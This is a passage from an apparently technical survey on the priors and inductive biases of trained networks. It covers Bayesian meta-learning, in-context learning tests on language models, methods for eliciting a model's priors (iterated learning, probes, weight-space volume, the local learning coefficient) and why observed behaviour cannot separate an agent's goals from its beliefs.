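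In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) examined how much the training settings contribute. They compared how often a fine-tuned model showed a persona in the training domain with how often it did so elsewhere. They converted each rate to a probit, its position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The results then lay close to a straight line. If the line had a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1, for example, a rate of 84% in the training domain would correspond to 50% elsewhere, and 50% would correspond to 16%.

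Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved models along the line. These settings reduced the spread of a persona mainly by weakening what the model learned in the training domain. Choosing which layers to train could change the slope. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers preserved most of what the model learned in the training domain but reduced misalignment elsewhere. The bias therefore depended more on which weights could change than on how fast or how long they changed. Qwen and Llama models of different sizes shared roughly the same line. However, both families are transformers pretrained on large collections of human text, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture and pretraining.

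## The priors that trained agents apply to their own evidence

The belief-updating claim is that a trained agent with fixed weights revises its beliefs as if by Bayes' rule. A short proof shows why a network trained on many different tasks might do this, with the distribution of training tasks as its prior. Small networks often match this prediction closely. Where they depart from it, the architecture and the optimiser appear to contribute a second prior.

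### Why training on many tasks leads to Bayesian prediction

In meta-learning, a network trains on tasks drawn from a distribution, so that it learns how to learn new tasks of the same kind. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, consider a network with memory that predicts a sequence one observation at a time. For each training sequence, a program draws a task θ from the task distribution P(θ), then draws the observations from that task. The network never receives θ. Its loss at each step is the negative log of the probability it assigned to the next observation.

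Averaged over tasks, a sequence x appears with probability

P(x) = Σ P(θ) × P(x | θ)

If the network gives it probability Q(x), the expected loss is

−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + KL(P‖Q)

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, and the second is zero only if Q equals P. The best possible network therefore predicts with

P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past)

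This is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by each task's posterior probability. The prior is P(θ), the distribution the developer drew the tasks from.

The proof holds for any training method, but it assumes that the network can represent the best predictor and that training finds it.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose each task is a coin, and its bias is its probability of landing heads. If the biases in training follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the best prediction after h heads in n tosses is

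P(heads) = (h + a) / (n + a + b)

Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and Beta(5,5) gives mostly biases near one half. The same tosses then lead to different predictions:

| Biases in training | After 8 heads in 10 | After 80 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Beta(5,5) | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 or 0.8, equally often | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The figure of 0.75 is also a frequency, because three quarters of the training sequences of uniform coins that begin with 8 heads in 10 tosses have heads on the next toss. An agent that predicted 0.65 after such a start would have an average loss 0.023 higher than necessary, and training would push its prediction up.

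To predict coin tosses well, the agent only has to remember how many heads and tails it has seen. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. Its memory states formed a lattice much like the one the two counts would form.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the Bayesian solution. Ten were prediction tasks, for which the networks were trained on log loss. The other four were two-armed bandits, for which they were trained on reward. In these, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown rewards and has to balance trying the less familiar option against using the one that has rewarded it more so far. On every task, the trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian solution. Networks with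 different random seeds differed early in training but converged on the same behaviour.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how much a learned prior reduces prediction loss. They trained one small transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on the first kind of coin. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors.

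### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) attribute this ability to the coherence of training documents. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, which they call a latent concept. When a prompt contains several examples of one task, the model infers the concept they share and continues the text to match. Here θ is the concept, and its prior is its frequency in the training text.

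Xie and colleagues supported this account with a small synthetic data set, on which both transformers and recurrent networks learned in context. Their theory covers documents generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, under conditions that make the concepts distinguishable. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theory does not prove that a model treats an arbitrary prompt this way.

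### When a network departs from its training prior

A developer can draw only a finite number of tasks, so the training distribution is a list. Suppose the developer draws three coin biases from a uniform distribution and gets 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. With this list as the prior, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is 0.57 after 8 heads in 10 tosses, and no number of heads can raise it above 0.6. An agent that used the uniform prior instead would do slightly worse on the three training coins but much better on a new coin with a bias of 0.9.

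*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests which prior a transformer uses. Each task was a list of eight hidden coefficients drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The transformer received up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and a noisy sum of those inputs weighted by the coefficients, and had to predict the sums. The experimenters varied the number of different tasks in training and compared the transformer with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over only the training tasks and achieves the lowest possible training loss. The generalising predictor has the full Gaussian prior, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients.

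With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it approached the generalising predictor. Training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the transformer towards the memorising predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and towards the generalising predictor above it. The transformer therefore did well on new tasks because it did not fully minimise its training loss.

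*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the switch with a second application of Bayes' rule, in which the hypotheses are the two predictors themselves. Training weighs each predictor by its loss and complexity, and the model's output is their weighted average. In an invented example, the memorising predictor's loss is lower by 0.01 per sequence, but its greater complexity makes it e¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable a priori, so it overtakes the generalising predictor after 100,000 sequences. With ten times as many tasks, the memorising predictor becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks. If the exponent rises to 10,000 and the advantage falls to 0.001, overtaking takes ten million sequences, and training may stop before then.

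This also explains transient generalisation, in which a network first approximates the generalising predictor and later the memorising one. It fits the results of Raventós and colleagues less well above the threshold, where extra training moved the transformer away from the memorising predictor. Under the simple version of the trade-off, a network should always end up approximating the memorising predictor unless it is too small to store it.

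### Two layers of prior

An agent's predictions depend on a prior over tasks, which comes from the training distribution, and a prior over predictors, which comes from the architecture and optimiser and includes a bias towards simple functions. Given enough training, the prior over tasks should determine the predictions for histories that are common in training, because any error there raises the loss. The prior over predictors matters most where the loss hardly constrains the network.

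For example, suppose an agent trained on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8 sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. Both coins explain this equally well, so Bayes' rule gives a 0.5 probability of heads on the next toss. But such a sequence appears only about once in 60 billion training sequences. A network that predicted 0.9 there would have almost the same training loss, so its answer depends on how it generalises from other histories.

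The second prior can also distort the first on ordinary training tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold at which the transformer stopped using the training prior, while adding layers or widening them raised it. Weight decay penalises large weights, and a larger network has more room to store a list of tasks. At 32,768 tasks, that list has 262,144 coefficients. These settings don't change the distribution of tasks, but each affects which prior over tasks the network appears to use.

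Feder and Urbanke report a different distortion, in which smaller transformers behaved roughly as if their prior left out structure that all the training sequences shared. In one of their data sets, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of independent parts, and the code that assigned pairs to symbols changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two transformers with two layers each had excess losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits per symbol, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor whose prior leaves out the pair structure. Transformers with eight layers reached 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for a Bayesian predictor whose prior includes it. The larger networks also trained on more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

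One can also estimate a model's prior over tasks from its output. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer on tosses of coins whose probabilities of heads were drawn uniformly. They then had it generate long sequences from an empty prompt and recorded the share of heads in each. The distribution of these shares estimates the model's prior. Starting from a prompt of observed tosses gives an estimate of the posterior instead. Iterated learning, which feeds a model's answers back to it as data, has a similar purpose. The estimated prior was close to uniform, and after 5 heads in 32 tosses the estimated posterior was close to the correct one, Beta(6,28). Aswadi and colleagues also found both transient generalisation and the switch between predictors in three families of tasks.

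### Coin tests on large language models

Nobody chose a prior over coins for a large language model, so researchers can only test whether its predictions are consistent with some prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with the martingale property. If the order of observations carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's probability for the next observation must equal its probability for any later one. Sampling the observations in between from its own predictions should therefore not change the prediction on average.

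After 8 heads in 10 tosses, an agent with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 0.75. If it generates the next toss itself, it gets heads three times in four and then predicts heads with probability 10/13, or 0.769. It gets tails one time in four and then predicts heads with probability 9/13, or 0.692. The average is 0.75 × 0.769 + 0.25 × 0.692 = 0.75, which matches the original prediction, as required. A model that moved to 0.80 after heads and 0.70 after tails would average 0.775, so on average it would become more confident of heads without any new evidence.

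Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple synthetic data. The property held over short generated sequences, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian inference requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. To illustrate the practical danger, they describe a clinical trial in which a model fills in the results of patients not yet observed and reaches a conclusion that depends on the order in which it fills them in.

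The result rules out Bayesian inference only with priors under which order is irrelevant. Most text contains trends, repetitions and patterns, so a model trained on text may reasonably give some probability to the hypothesis that a string of tosses has a pattern too. Such a prior can violate the martingale property without breaking Bayes' rule, though it would be the wrong prior for a clinical trial.

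Results from other tests differ on whether the prior or the updating is at fault. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often start with a poor prior for coins but then update roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Observed tosses also influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias. In *BayesBench* (2026), models received up to 100 tosses, one at a time. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to one half, while larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

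A prior concentrated around one half could explain the smaller models' predictions. With Beta(50,50), for example, 75 heads in 100 tosses give a prediction of only 0.625. The larger models' predictions are harder to explain this way, because almost any prior that allows moderate biases gives a prediction near 0.75 after the same tosses. One possible cause is later training on reward, since the proof that leads to 0.75 depends on the log loss. A model that earns a point for each correct guess does best by always guessing heads when heads is more likely, so its probability for "heads" approaches 1.

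### Beliefs outside the training distribution

An agent that has learned its training prior well will continue to apply it when conditions change. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where hidden cheese is in the corner 90% of the time. It then notices a smell that is three times as likely if the cheese is elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the odds for the corner are 0.9 to 0.3, so the mouse should still expect the cheese there with probability 0.75. If the mouse notices the same smell in new mazes where the cheese is in the corner only 10% of the time, it will still estimate 0.75 from its training prior, although the correct probability is about 0.04.

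This mouse goes to the corner because of a belief about cheese, whereas the mouse in the earlier experiments ignored cheese it could see. The two behave the same way until the cheese is visible or the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the prior. An observer who only sees a mouse go to the corner cannot tell whether training gave it the wrong goal or the wrong expectation.

More evidence does not help if the truth lies outside the hypotheses the agent has learned. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences whose symbols each encoded two independent parts, this time with a fixed code, and then shuffled the labels so the parts were no longer independent. They calculated that a Bayesian predictor with the training prior would keep losing 2.24 bits per symbol compared with a predictor that knew the source, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer was losing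 2.31 bits per symbol and the Bayesian predictor 2.30.

When the source changed partway through a sequence, which never happened in training, the transformers adapted as slowly as a Bayesian predictor that assumes a constant source. For example, if such a predictor has a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees 100 heads followed by 100 tails, it predicts heads with probability 0.5, although anyone who thought the coin might have been swapped would expect tails.

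*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayesian agents also treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds. If an agent's prior for a new coin averages one half, it values a single bet on that coin the same as one on a coin it knows to be fair. The paper describes changes to meta-training that make agents act differently when they lack knowledge.

In these examples, the network's errors are the ones that its training prior predicts. It is unclear whether this holds in general outside the training distribution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reports that Reuter and co-authors found that in-context learners often stayed close to a Bayesian baseline when the test data differed from the training data. But in the regression task, Aswadi and colleagues found that a transformer trained on eight tasks matched neither the memorising nor the generalising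 posterior when the prompt came from a new task. They do not know whether the model had departed from both or their method had failed, because the method requires the model's predictions to become insensitive to order over long sequences.

Theoretical guarantees mainly cover small shifts between the training and test distributions. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) cites a proof by Ma and co-authors that, for one class of regression problems, training on a suitably broad prior gives the best possible rate of learning on any test distribution close enough to that prior. Close enough means that there is a limit on how much more common any kind of task can be in the test than in training, so the guarantee does not cover kinds of task that training left out.

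A developer can also train the agent to infer its prior. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) trains a transformer on data from many different priors. Before each target task, the transformer sees several data sets generated from the same prior as that task. For example, after seeing tosses of twenty nearly fair coins from one mint, it can treat 8 heads in 10 tosses of a new coin from that mint as mostly luck. The training distribution acts as a prior over priors, which may itself be wrong.

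### Whether the computation inside is Bayesian

Matching a Bayesian predictor does not show that a network represents hypotheses and updates their probabilities. For sequences of up to ten tosses, a table with 66 entries, one for each possible pair of counts, gives exactly the right predictions. The formula (h + 1)/(n + 2) also gives them, without representing a distribution over biases. Feder and Urbanke caution that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". They suggest that attention collects the relevant counts and later parts of the network turn them into a forecast.

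A single prediction reveals even less about the underlying beliefs. The probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5 if all coins are fair, and also if half the coins always land heads and the other half always land tails. After one head, the probability that the same coin lands heads again is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Mikulik and colleagues learned a map from their network's memory states to those of the Bayesian agent, and another in the opposite direction. The first map preserved the predictions well, so the network's memory contained the information that the Bayesian agent uses. The reverse map was sometimes inaccurate, probably because the network stores more than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but the network may store them as different states.

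Comparing states provides only weak evidence by itself. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that mapped closely onto the Bayesian ones, probably because a large random network sends almost every history to a different state. A flexible enough map can recover the counts from those states. Aswadi and colleagues describe more direct evidence from an experiment by Shai and co-authors. In transformers trained on data from a hidden Markov model, a simple linear readout of the internal activations recovered the posterior over the hidden state.

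These computations differ on unfamiliar inputs. After eleven tosses, the formula still gives the Bayesian answer, while the table has no entry. Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on sequences of 20 steps, and in the examples they show, the networks still tracked the Bayesian solution at 30 steps. The networks had therefore learned something more general than a table, at least over that range.

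## How priors and inductive biases can be identified

Different methods for identifying priors measure different priors. Repeated training runs reveal the bias of the training process, while questioning a finished model reveals the prior it uses to interpret evidence. Other methods estimate the volume of weight space around a trained network, or change one part of the training set-up to see which bias changes.

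### Counting outcomes on ambiguous data

The most direct method is to train many networks on data that fit two rules equally well, changing only the random seed, and then count how many networks follow each rule on inputs where the rules give different answers. This method extends the earlier experiments on learned goals.

If a share p of N runs follows one rule, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N) on either side of p. The number of runs therefore grows with the square of the precision:

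| Half-width of the interval | Runs needed if the share is near 50% | Runs needed if the share is near 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 97 | 62 |
| 5 percentage points | 385 | 246 |
| 1 percentage point | 9,604 | 6,147 |

If 80 of 100 mice go to the corner, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%, so the odds for the corner are between about 2.5 and 6.5 to 1. Measuring rare outcomes takes far more runs. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs produce some goal requires 299 runs in which that goal never appears. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one agent with an unusual preference among 512, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005% to 1.1%.

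A strong bias can be measured with fewer runs by adding evidence against it to the training data. Suppose each maze that distinguishes the two goals favours the cheese over the corner by 10 to 1, and that runs learn each goal equally often once the training data contain three such mazes. If training is approximately Bayesian, the prior odds for the corner were about 1,000 to 1. Estimating odds that extreme without these mazes, by counting how often runs learn each goal, would take thousands of runs.

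Every run requires a full round of training. The result also depends on which rules the experimenter thought of, as the apparent preference for colour over shape showed. The count combines the effects of the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser, so it does not measure the function prior alone.

### Feeding a model's answers back to it

Iterated learning is a method from psychology for eliciting people's priors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. To elicit its prior on how long men live, they gave the model a man's current age and asked it to predict his age at death. They then drew a new current age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again in a fresh prompt. After enough rounds, the predictions should follow the model's prior, whatever the first age was.

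To see why, suppose the model's estimate h already has the prior distribution p(h). The experimenter draws data d from p(d | h), so over many chains the data have the distribution p(d). If the model is Bayesian and samples its next estimate h′ from its posterior, that estimate has the distribution

Σ p(d) × p(h′ | d) = p(h′)

where the sum runs over all possible data. A round leaves the prior unchanged, which makes it a stationary distribution of the chain. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, the chain normally converges to this distribution from any start. Statisticians call the procedure a Gibbs sampler.

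For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and the model's prior probability for the 0.8 coin is 0.3. The model sees one toss per round. If every chain starts with the 0.8 coin, the model picks that coin in 52% of chains after one round, 37% after two, 32% after three and 31% after four.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity, which takes at most a few thousand short prompts. The most common predictions for lifespans, film lengths and other everyday quantities matched those from experiments on people. Zhu and Griffiths also elicited dates for speculative events, and the median for superhuman AI was 2042. They then tested whether a recovered prior could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about proteins and genes. For proteins that switch genes on, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, hardly better than the 0.85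 for a uniform prior. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlation was 0.79 with the recovered prior and 0.72 with the uniform prior, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error.

The proof requires the model to sample from its posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a model that instead reports the proportion it has just seen can appear to have a prior that it doesn't have. With ten tosses per round, a model that sees 6 heads answers 60%, and the next ten tosses come from a coin with that bias. The number of heads changes at random from round to round, as in genetic drift, until it reaches 0 or 10 and stays there. The final distribution has peaks at both extremes, which looks like a prior belief that all coins are totally biased. Zhu and Griffiths had found such a distribution for GPT-4.

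Cui and Yu propose varying the starting value. Chains that sample from a posterior eventually stop depending on where they started, whereas a model that repeats the observed proportion ends at all heads in 30% of chains that start from 3 heads in 10. GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like a model that repeats the proportion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same distribution from every start, centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o also passed this check, but nearly all its chains ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at the other extreme. A result may therefore misrepresent the prior even if it does not depend on the starting value.

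Other assumptions can fail too:

- Language models are often poor at random sampling. On *UnpredictaBench* (2026), the best model scored 41% when the prompt described the distribution and 26% when the model had to infer it.
- The experimenter chooses how to generate data from each answer, and the model may assume something different. *PriorProbe* (2026) warns that such a mismatch can bias the distribution on which the chain settles. If GPT-4 assumed that questions about lifespan usually concern old men, drawing ages uniformly would distort its apparent prior.
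- The prior may depend on the wording. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that verbal hints about the shape of a curve acted like a prior on how models completed it, and that wrong hints misled them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) questions whether any language model has a single fixed prior to elicit.

One can avoid the sampling problem by reading the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave models random strings of letters and asked by how many places a cipher had shifted the alphabet. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so a preference among the 26 answers must come from the model. For each prompt i they computed yᵢ, the logarithm of an answer's probability relative to that of a reference answer. With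 m prompts, their estimate for that answer simplifies to

Σ yᵢ / (m + τσ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ sets how strongly the estimate shrinks towards equal probabilities. This is nearly an average. Gemma 3 4B strongly preferred one shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely. The method needs access to these probabilities, and so far Cheng and colleagues have applied it only to prompts without evidence. Their narrow uncertainty intervals describe the average over prompts of one kind and do not cover other wordings.

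Iterated learning can also be applied to training itself, by training each network on the previous one's outputs. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes this for language models and cites a proof by Ren and co-authors that repeated rounds steadily amplify the prior's biases if in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. With fine-tuning, however, some properties of the language rose and fell instead of changing steadily, so the last generation need not be a sample from any prior.

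### Testing what a network assumes on new tasks

A network trained to predict sequences might have learned the mechanism that generates them or only enough regularities to predict them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, distinguish these possibilities with an inductive-bias probe. The experimenter postulates a world model, which assigns a state to every input. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The experimenter then

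- labels every state 0 or 1 at random and builds a small data set from these labels
- fine-tunes a copy of the network on it and records the predictions for new inputs
- repeats this with many random labellings.

If the network relies on the board, it should make the same prediction for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often make different predictions for lists that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues score these two properties separately because a network that always answers 0 would score perfectly on the first.

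A pretrained transformer nearly always predicted legal Othello moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. The pretrained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, and predicting a legal move doesn't require distinguishing those boards.

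In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that described its predictions. They found a different, nonsensical law in each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses and positions.

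The probe needs only one pretrained network, but it takes dozens or hundreds of fine-tuning runs. It can test only for world models that the experimenter proposes, and fine-tuning adds its own bias. The data format may also matter. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the orbit transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring positions. The network learned this correspondence only roughly, and it could not have computed gravity without accurate distances.

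### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Weight-space methods start from a trained network and estimate how probable similar networks are under the initial distribution of weights. Scherlis and Belrose measure similarity by the KL divergence between the networks' outputs, averaged over a sample of inputs. Their neighbourhood of the trained network contains all weights reachable from it in a straight line without the divergence rising above a threshold, usually 0.01.

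To estimate its volume, they draw a random direction and search for the distance r at which the divergence crosses the threshold. For a network with n weights,

volume = (volume of a unit ball in n dimensions) × (average of rⁿ over directions)

Changing the weights in some directions never affects the outputs, so r is infinite in those directions. This happens, for example, with the weights attached to a pixel that is always blank. Weighting each point by its density under the Gaussian distribution of starting weights keeps the total finite and turns it into a probability.

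The average is unbiased but very hard to estimate. In a network with 31 million weights, a direction in which r is 1% larger contributes about 10^134,000 times as much, so the result depends on rare directions that a sample of 100 or even 3,000 will almost certainly miss. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use preconditioning, which samples flat directions more often and corrects for the oversampling. The running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores are enough to identify these directions.

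Since the estimate is unbiased and never negative, the chance that it is at least k times the true volume is at most 1/k. Large overestimates are therefore unlikely, but no similar bound applies to underestimates, so a preconditioner that gives larger estimates is generally more accurate.

The estimate mentioned earlier for Pythia 31M, about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), amounts to 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits of an ordinary floating-point number. The excess may mean that the estimate is still far too low, or that training moved many weights to values that were improbable at initialization. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that nobody knows how close their estimates are to the truth.

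The estimates nevertheless varied between networks as expected. Volume shrank as Pythia learned. An image network with 3.4 million weights, deliberately trained to fail on some held-out images, ended with a smaller volume than a normally trained one. Its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the normal network's only when it began to overfit.

Estimating the odds of one goal over another would require much smaller errors. If the log-probabilities of two agents are both in the hundreds of millions, an error of one part in a million changes the odds by a factor of more than 10^100. The neighbourhood also covers only one way to compute a function. Reordering 1,000 hidden units gives about 10^2,567 equivalent networks elsewhere in weight space.

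### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The LLC describes how volume changes with the permitted loss, so estimating it does not require the volume itself. The usual method starts at the trained weights w* and adds small random steps by Langevin dynamics, with a pull back towards w* so that the weights stay nearby. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

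where n is the number of examples and β the inverse temperature, often set to 1/log n.

For a single weight w with loss aw²/2, let κ = nβa. The samples have variance 1/κ, so their average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) and λ̂ is ½, the correct value.

The same example shows how the settings can distort the result. With steps of size ε, as in the SGLD update of Welling and Teh, the variance is too large and the estimate becomes ½/(1 − εκ/4). This is 0.67 when εκ is 1 and 1 when εκ is 2, and the weights diverge when εκ is above 4. But if another direction is a thousand times flatter, the samples need about a thousand times as many steps to spread along it, and a chain that stops early underestimates that direction's contribution. A pull of strength g towards w* also lowers the estimate. When the steps are small, it lowers it to ½ × κ/(κ + g), which is ¼ when g equals κ.

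The temperature used to estimate the LLC determines the scale at which the loss is sampled. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². Very close to zero the second term dominates, so the true LLC is ½. But at nβ = 1,000, most samples lie where the first term dominates, and the estimate is close to ¼. The lower figure may be more relevant for a finite data set, but comparing estimates for two networks at different temperatures would be misleading.

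Elliott and colleagues used a version of the sampling method that adapts the step size to each weight. They sampled weights near six checkpoints per stage of the mouse's learning in each of 25 agents, or 450 checkpoints in all. Because the LLC depends on the loss surface as well as the weights, they recommend estimating it on the same mixture of mazes when comparing agents trained on different mixtures. Researchers can also calibrate the settings on deep linear networks, for which exact values are known. Impossible results, such as the negative estimates in the toy model of polygons, reveal only some errors.

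### Susceptibilities and the choice of training data

The samples used to estimate an LLC can also predict how a small change in the data would affect the network. Suppose a developer changes the training mixture so that the loss L becomes L + hΔL, where h is a small number. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, and E[φ] its average over the posterior near the trained network. Differentiating this average gives

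dE[φ]/dh = −nβ × Cov(φ, ΔL)

This rate is a susceptibility. The developer can compute the covariance from the existing samples without retraining the network. For example, let L = w²/2, nβ = 100, φ = w and ΔL = w. The samples have variance 0.01, so the formula gives −100 × 0.01 = −1. This is correct because the minimum of w²/2 + hw is at w = −h, which falls by 1 for each unit increase in h.

As Elliott and colleagues recount, Baker and co-authors measured susceptibilities, which are how much the LLC of one part of a network responds to changes in the data when the other weights are held fixed. A part that responds strongly to a certain kind of text probably helps to process it. In 2026, Wang and Murfet proposed using this relationship in reverse, which they called patterning. The developer decides how several measured quantities should change, then uses the susceptibilities to predict which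 changes to the data would produce that result. For the mouse, the developer could change the positions of the cheese or the reward.

Susceptibilities are subject to the same sampling errors as the LLC, and they describe only small changes near the current weights. If adding more mazes with moved cheese would lead training to a different region, samples from the current region may not show this. The formula describes the posterior, so its predictions for SGD need separate tests. Elliott and colleagues suggest extending susceptibilities to reinforcement learning as future work.

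### Changing one part of training

None of these measurements shows where a bias comes from. To find out, an experimenter can hold the data fixed and change only the architecture, the optimiser or the starting weights.

Liu and colleagues did this with the architecture. They gave transformers continuous coordinates, added noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to correct small errors, and varied how many past positions the networks received. They then tested how well a linear readout of the internal activations could recover two sets of quantities. One was the gravitational force, which Newton's account uses to compute each next position. The other was the shape of the ellipse, which Kepler's account extends. The results, as R², were:

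| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The short context changed which account the network represented more precisely, but it did not rule out either one, because two successive positions in these simulations are normally enough to determine both the force and the ellipse. The networks with long contexts made better long-range predictions, so predictive accuracy would not have identified the Newtonian network. But Liu and colleagues did not apply the probe of Vafa and colleagues to their networks, and being able to read the force from a network does not prove that the network uses it.

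Interventions also need many seeds when the outcome is a choice between two goals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of agents that seek the corner, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 390 runs in each of two conditions. The experimenter can use the same 780 runs to compare two architectures, two optimisers and two scales of starting weights by dividing them equally among the eight combinations, because each comparison then uses all 780 runs.

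Sometimes a bias comes from a combination of factors. If 20% of mice seek the corner under three combinations of architecture and optimiser and 80% do under the fourth, neither factor alone explains the bias. Changing one factor can also make the setting of another unsuitable. For example, a learning rate that suits a narrow network may be wrong for a wide one. The dispute over guess and check also showed that poorly scaled starting weights can hide an optimiser's advantage.

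### Why behaviour does not determine goal and belief together

Even unlimited behavioural data may leave an agent's goal uncertain if its beliefs are also unknown. Suppose an agent chooses the action a with the highest expected value,

Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

where P(s) is its probability for state s, and U(a, s) the value it places on the result of a in that state. Now multiply each P(s) by any positive number c(s), rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and divide each U(a, s) by the same c(s). The factors cancel in every term, so the new agent ranks all actions exactly as the old one did.

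Consider two mice that must search for hidden cheese either in the corner or elsewhere:

| | Mouse A | Mouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the cheese is in the corner | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Value of cheese found in the corner | 1 | 1.8 |
| Value of cheese found elsewhere | 1 | 0.2 |
| Expected value of searching the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected value of searching elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Mouse A wants cheese and expects it in the corner. Mouse B has no such expectation but cares much more about cheese in the corner than cheese elsewhere. Their responses to evidence do not distinguish them either. After the smell from the earlier example, which triples the odds that the cheese is elsewhere, both still value searching the corner three times as highly as searching elsewhere.

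An experimenter could show each mouse two pieces of cheese, one in the corner and one elsewhere. Mouse A, which searched the corner because it expected cheese there, would be indifferent, while mouse B, which prefers cheese from the corner, would choose that piece. But this test identifies the goal behind the earlier searches only if the mouse values visible and hidden cheese equally. Some assumption about goals or beliefs is always necessary, because any set of choices can also be explained by different beliefs if the values are rescaled to compensate.

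How the agent interprets evidence is also unknown. *PriorProbe* notes that different combinations of priors and likelihoods can produce indistinguishable behaviour. A mouse that gives the corner a probability of 0.75 after the smell may have started at 0.9 and updated correctly, or started at 0.75 and ignored the smell. Testing the mouse with more smells of different strengths would distinguish these two cases, but not mouse A from mouse B. Iterated learning avoids the problem only by assuming that the model reports its beliefs and that it interprets the data as the experimenter does.

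### Goals, frontier agents and untested situations

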